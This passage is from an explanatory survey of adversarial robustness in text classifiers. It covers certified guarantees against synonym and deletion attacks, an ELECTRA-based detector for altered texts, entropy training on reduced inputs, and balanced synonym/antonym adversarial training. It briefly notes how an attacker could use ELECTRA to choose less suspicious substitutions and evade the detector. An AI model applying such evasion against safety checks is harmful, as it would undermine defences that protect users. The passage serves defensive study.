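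Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, developed versions of this vote for substitution, deletion, insertion and reordering. For substitution, the copies contain close synonyms more often than distant ones. Swapping a word for its nearest synonym counts as a change of size 1, for its second nearest as 2, and so on. If the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up at most p_B, the label is safe for changes with a combined size of up to

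R = max{ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/ε},

where a smaller ε means more random variation in the copies. With ε = 0.1, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 23. An attacker could then replace any 23 words with their nearest synonyms, or any five with their fourth nearest, without changing the label. The shares are estimates from 100,000 copies of each text, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

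Deletion removes each word from a copy with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. The table gives the share of texts that the smoothed BERT, using the least random variation, classified correctly and with a guarantee.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, unaltered texts | Certified against synonyms | Certified against deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
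| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 91.4% |

These rates seem to show almost no downside, but they set no minimum number of changes, so they can include texts whose guarantees cover very few. Requiring guarantees to cover more changes lowers the rates, eventually to zero. More random variation allows larger guarantees, but it reduced the IMDB figure for synonyms from 89.6% to 78.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested texts that had already fooled ordinary models. Averaged over LSTM and BERT classifiers, certified accuracy was 88.0% on TextFooler's texts and 77.1% on texts from what they call input reduction. The ordinary models got all of those shortened texts wrong, so the procedure must have been a deletion attack, not Feng and colleagues' probe.

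The 77.1% counts every return to the original label as a success, even though some of the shortened texts may no longer support that label. ChatGPT judged that about a quarter of them no longer had a similar meaning to the originals.

A guarantee against deletion can even require overstability. If a model's answer is guaranteed not to change when any one word is deleted, the model must still answer "Stanford University" when the question about the Super Bowl no longer names the Broncos. The guarantee is useful only if the text still supports the answer after every permitted deletion, which is more likely for a long review than for a short question.

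### Detecting altered texts

A detector tries to catch altered texts without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the network ELECTRA for this. ELECTRA was originally trained to spot words that another network had replaced, and substitution attacks leave the same kind of trace.

The method gives every word a probability of being a replacement and masks the five most suspicious words. It then queries the classifier with the original and masked texts and calculates

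S = (f(x) − f(x_masked))²,

where f is the confidence in the label of the unmasked text. It flags the text if S is above 0.09, which means that the confidence moved by more than 0.3. An altered text often has a label that depends on a few odd words, while an ordinary text usually keeps its label without its five strangest words.

Zhu and colleagues tested four attacks on BERT with three datasets. A randomly chosen altered text had a higher S than a randomly chosen ordinary text between 96.5% and 98.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught at least 96.3% of altered ones.

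A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high if attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million messages were altered, the detector would catch about 980 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. The test texts also came from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Since ELECTRA is public, an attacker could use it to choose less suspicious replacements. Deleting a word leaves no replacement to find, so the method has less evidence for detecting deletion attacks.

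Enhos and colleagues turned their dictionary of harmful swaps into a defence that needs no detector. It treats every review as attacked and reverses the highest-scoring swaps, for example by changing "brainy" back to "brilliant". They report that, against three of four attacks, it beat the earlier defences they tested. It depends on the dictionary containing the right swaps, and it can alter a review whose writer meant "brainy".

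### Training a model to be unsure

None of these defences teaches a model to notice that a question has lost its subject. Feng and colleagues tried to do this by using input reduction to produce training material. They reduced every training text, collected the shortest versions that kept the model's answer, and trained the model further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum runs over ordinary texts x and rewards confidence in the right answer y. The second runs over reduced texts x̃ and rewards entropy, H, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers. With two labels, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.10, while an even split has 0.69. The constant λ, which was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, sets the balance between the sums.

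| | Accuracy on full inputs | Mean length after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 words | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 words | 27.7 → 32.4 (entailment) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 words | 40.6 → 51.9 |

After the extra training, the model needed more words to keep its answer, and the remaining words made more sense to people. The question about Astor's money had been reduced to "did", but now it could be reduced only to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence on the shortened question fell from 0.91 to 0.52. A question about whom the Broncos defeated had been reduced to "Who the defeat the", but its new shortened version included both "Broncos" and "AFC Championship game".

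Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, so the model did not become unsure of everything. But the repair was only partial. People scored 51.6 on the new SQuAD remainders, well below their 80.6 on full questions. On SNLI, the human score rose by only a few points for entailment and contradiction pairs and fell slightly for neutral pairs.

Cutting words at random to the same lengths did not improve accuracy or lengthen the remainders. A random cut may often leave a text on which the model is already unsure, while input reduction finds the texts on which it is wrongly confident.

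Some of these methods train models to respond to shortened texts in opposite ways. Hase and colleagues trained on texts with 50% to 95% of their tokens missing, and Zhang and colleagues on texts missing 30% to 70% of their words. Both kept the original labels, which encouraged confident answers, whereas Feng and colleagues rewarded uncertainty. The two goals are compatible if the model can tell which shortened texts still contain enough evidence. For example, it should usually stay confident about a long review that has lost a third of its words, but become uncertain when a question has been cut down to the word "did".

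### When protection covers too much

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the conflict to how a defence measures the size of a change. Let x₁ be an altered input with the same right label as the original x, and x₂ one with a different right label. The measure fits the task only if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

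for every such pair. Counting changed words fails this test. Deleting "not" from "this film is not worth seeing" is one change, and it reverses the right label. "This movie is not worth watching" has two changes and the same right label. A model that must keep its answer under any two changes has to ignore the loss of "not". If the guarantee is small enough to exclude that deletion, it covers no changes at all.

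Constructing a measure that always fits is provably as hard as classifying every input perfectly. A synonym list is a better guide than a word count because it would rule out deleting "not", but it can still allow changes such as replacing "kid" with "girl".

Tramèr and colleagues experimented with images of handwritten digits. One model had a guarantee of 87% accuracy as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They altered images within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. The model's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automatic method and on only 12% of those altered by hand. More robust models matched people's labels less often. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong for many of these images.

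The result doesn't cover every kind of overstability. The paper's definition requires that people give the altered image a new label, which excludes images nobody can label. It would therefore cover a question changed to ask about the Panthers instead of the Broncos, but not a question reduced to "did".

### Both weaknesses in the same text model

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) ran the closest test on text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and attacked each model in two ways. A synonym attack, similar to TextFooler, succeeded if the model changed its answer. An antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. They left out neutral pairs because an antonym often doesn't change the correct label for those pairs.

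They compared ordinary training with A2T, a form of adversarial training, and SAFER, a random-smoothing method that replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. Their own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both synonyms and antonyms. The table shows its better-performing version on BERT.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
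| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER protected best against synonym substitutions but made both models more likely to miss an antonym. A2T protected less and left the antonym results almost unchanged. So a defence against synonym substitutions doesn't always increase overstability, but neither of these defences reduced it by more than a point. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off with SAFER on a second task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates.

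The antonym rates overstate the number of errors, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the right answer. Changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" makes no difference if the hypothesis depends on another part of the sentence. The increase under SAFER is better evidence than the rates, since these harmless substitutions inflate the rates both before and after training.

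Part of the increase may come from the synonym list. Chen and colleagues chose synonyms by their closeness in GloVe word vectors, but such vectors often place opposites close together too. If the list contained some opposites, SAFER trained the model to ignore the same changes that the antonym attack later made. In that case, removing the opposites might weaken the trade-off.

Balanced training addresses this by treating the two kinds of change differently. For each text x, it makes one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with antonyms, x_a, and adds the penalty

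α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a)).

The function d measures the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and α and β set the weight of each part. The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original.

On BERT, this lowered the success of both attacks without reducing accuracy, so a model can improve on both weaknesses at once. But it gave much less protection against synonyms than SAFER did. Because both the training and the test used antonym swaps, the model may have learned to recognise pairs of opposites without becoming better at noticing a missing word. Chen and colleagues did not run input reduction on their models, and Feng and colleagues did not test theirs against synonym attacks.
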